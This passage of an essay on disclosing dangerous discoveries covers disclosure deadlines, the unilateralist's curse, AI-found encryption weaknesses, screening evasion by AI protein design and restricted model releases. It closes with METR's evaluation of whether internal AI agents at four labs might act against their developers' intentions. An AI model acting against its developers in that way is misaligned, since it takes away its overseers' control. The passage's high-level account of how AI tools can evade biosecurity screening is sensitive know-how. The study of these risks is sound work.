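A team can always publish a method later but cannot take it back after publishing it, which is a good reason to begin with the more secretive options. That reason is weaker if other people are close to the same discovery, because one of them may then decide how the world finds out.

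Private briefings alone have a poor record. Officials across the American government heard the Nth Country physicists' talk, and no known decision followed. Software researchers have long dealt with this problem by setting a deadline. They report a flaw to the program's maker, commonly allow about 90 days for a repair, and then publish, so the maker has time to fix the flaw but cannot safely ignore it.

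### When publication helps defenders

The deadline works because a software company can usually fix the flaw and send the fix to its customers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the same holds for AI research. They argued that this depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. People discussing AI had borrowed conclusions from computer security, where disclosure often favours defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe warned that it might not do so in AI.

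A case from July 2026 met the conditions for openness almost perfectly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was meant to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK was still a candidate for an American standard and no system in use depended on it, so secrecy would have protected nobody and might have let a weak method become a standard. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that Anthropic's model worked largely alone for about 60 hours and found a weakness that two years of expert review had missed. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of some 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

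In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a finding about an old system that people still used. According to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026), the company's AI agents and a group of cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys and to break the keys themselves. Longer keys remained secure, so users could switch to them, as DES users had been able to do. American standards had stopped approving such short keys for new signatures more than a decade earlier, and the announcement mainly put at risk people who had not yet replaced old equipment.

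Deciding what to publish is harder in biology because defences take years to develop. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that existing security measures suit dangerous materials much better than dangerous information. They recommended that scientists anticipate hazards before doing the work, consider how much the results would help both good and bad actors, and disclose them in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

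The first recommendation requires a good deal of foresight. The mousepox team, for example, had been trying to sterilise mice. The second can leave experts divided, as they were over horsepox. The third is easier to follow, because a team can tell the people who build defences before it tells everyone else, even if it cannot predict every misuse.

Lewis and colleagues examined a case that shows a drawback of withholding information. In 2013 Californian researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, and withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin did. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the researchers knew, but it made it harder for others to discover that the precaution was unnecessary.

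### The unilateralist's curse

A team may weigh all this carefully and still not control the outcome, because other teams can make the same discovery. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers people who can each take an action that affects all the others. If each relies on her own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should, even if all of them care only about the common good.

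Suppose five teams make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each team independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 41 percent. With ten equally careful teams, it rises to about 65 percent.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the first team to publish may be the one that most underestimated the harm. In 2019, a student decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, but this made little difference because two others released theirs.

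Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", by which people in this position give some weight to what the others would decide. If the five teams published only with a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than 1 percent if their mistakes are independent. If all five relied on the same study, they would be wrong together whenever it was faulty, and the chance of a wrong decision would still be 10 percent.

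Giving every team a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose publication would do good, and each of five teams independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. All five will agree to publish only 59 percent of the time, and the public will miss a useful warning the other 41 percent.

The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that independent people can largely escape the unilateralist's curse by allowing for their own fallibility. A team that knows four others face the same choice can demand stronger evidence before it publishes. To limit the group's chance of a wrong release to 10 percent, each of the five teams would have to reduce its own to about 2 percent. Teams can do this, but one working in secret may not know how many others there are.

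Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support their principle. Some cases since 1945 support this concession. *The Progressive*, for example, printed Howard Morland's article against the advice of several readers, and no harm from it is known. But the curse matters most for rare disasters, and a few decades without one are weak evidence of how likely they are.

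### A review body for Microsoft's paper

In October 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by a Microsoft-led team. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they helped the software's makers improve it.

They published the conclusions and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation in Geneva. A researcher who wants the material must tell IBBIS who she is, where she works and how she intends to use it. Biosecurity experts review the request, and anyone they approve signs an agreement on how to use the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the arrangement.

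Microsoft's team had an easier task than the bird flu researchers, who could find no agency willing to decide who could read their work. Makers of screening software most needed the details of the Microsoft paper, and they were a small group that already worked with the team. The arrangement shows that tiered access can work for one paper with a willing sponsor. It would be harder to run for hundreds of papers a year, and IBBIS still has to decide whose scientists to trust.

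AI companies have applied a version of the idea to their products. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI restricts its biology model GPT-Rosalind to trusted users, and that Anthropic does the same with Claude Science. The companies choose those users themselves, so a scientist they turn down has no independent body like IBBIS to ask instead.

### Where a demonstration may break the law

Microsoft's team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* recommends the same restraint to anyone who finds a gap in DNA screening. Acquiring a dangerous organism, or even a controlled gene, could be a crime regardless of motive, and proving that the threat works in practice can make the information hazard worse. On this view, any laboratory work should probably be left to professional threat assessors working under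 strict secrecy.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, may set a similar limit. Its members promise not to develop, produce or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification, and to enforce the ban on their own territory. The treaty binds states, so a private demonstrator would answer to national law. She could argue, with some support from the wording, that exposing a weakness is a protective purpose, but a prosecutor or a court would decide that only after she had made the organism.

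The limit applies to materials, so people may still design on paper, much as the Pennsylvania physicists could calculate without plutonium. It also means that outsiders can show that a screening system missed an order, but can seldom show that a criminal could have used what it missed. *The Guardian* kept its smallpox order well within the limit, and this caution weakened its evidence.

### Glasswing and the open models

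In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, instead of releasing it to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Under a programme called Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations that run or maintain important software, including Cisco, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

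The value of such a programme depends on how long the advantage lasts. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed that open-weight models would take "something like six months" to match the restricted ones at finding flaws. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and he expected that criminals would then use them cheaply and without leaving traces for the police.

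His six months ended in October 2026, and no public test had settled whether he was right. A fair test would have to make an open model search a whole program, because recognising a flaw in a passage that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it. Overall, the best open models were still some months behind the leading companies' models, which suggests that the advantage was shrinking but had not vanished.

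According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, EigenCloud founder Sreeram Kannan announced that two students had used AI agents over a weekend to reproduce about 80 percent of another withheld result. The result was a Google advance in a calculation that a future quantum computer would need to break the signatures protecting Bitcoin. The figure is Kannan's own, and he announced it while launching a public contest on the same problem, so it deserves caution. If it is roughly correct, withholding the details did little to delay others.

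### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had already told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they did not name the affected methods, describe their techniques or give the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

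The announcement followed a confused week. The previous weekend, 21 cryptographers had launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on disclosing breaks in encryption. Its website listed a "Forthcoming" statement, and the person who publicised it worked at Anthropic, although he stressed that the group was independent (Otto 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). By Monday the German cybersecurity agency was examining claims that somebody had broken 2,048-bit RSA (Tangermann 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that the companies were sitting on such discoveries.

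That Monday Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. On Wednesday American agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe Saturday's statements as an attempt to calm the fears caused by these mixed messages. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) blames the lack of detail, which left room for speculation about banks and large parts of the internet.

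Staying silent would have caused less alarm but would probably have been worse, because governments and criminals can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method. Every month of delay therefore exposes more secrets. A remedy also existed, and it takes years to adopt. An executive order of June 2026 had given American agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems to it, and until 2035 to finish. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA then urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up immediately, and that it referred to the companies' discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the conversion of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. The switch was already under way, but few earlier findings by outsiders are linked so directly to an official decision.

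The warning also helped rivals, even without technical detail, by showing them that weaknesses existed and that an AI model could find them, much as the bombing of Hiroshima had shown other countries' physicists that a bomb would work. Each reassurance narrowed the search. The companies ruled out the post-quantum standards and a connection to Anthropic's published papers, and Britain's cyber agency told the *Financial Times* that the discovery concerned other methods in current use. Norris Bradbury's policy of silence would have prevented such hints, but it was of little use once the government had to tell users to change their systems.

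The companies argued against limits on American research into encryption because laboratories in other countries are working on it too. Two companies had made such findings separately within a few months, which supports their argument but also suggests that the secret may not last long.

The public can check little of this. The chief technical officer of Britain's cyber agency said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), but the NSA had briefed his agency, so his word is not fully independent of the American government's. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The Cryptography Incident Review Group would be a natural judge. Anthropic showed the group the theoretical attack before publishing it, but nobody has announced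 whether the group also saw the withheld findings, and it has no known power to demand them.

### Outside evaluators and secret evidence

Another way to let outsiders check secret work is to show it to a few of them and let them publish their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluator METR assessed the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning.

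METR has developed ways to help readers judge reports with gaps in them. In the four-company report, it stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. It had read five passages omitted from the public version of the risk report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with its review, so its access let it influence what the company told the public.

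Readers of such a review can see which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see themselves, though they have to take METR's word for those conclusions. Readers of the encryption warning had less information. Johnson pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the weaknesses only undermined some of the mathematical assumptions behind the affected methods or broke those methods completely.
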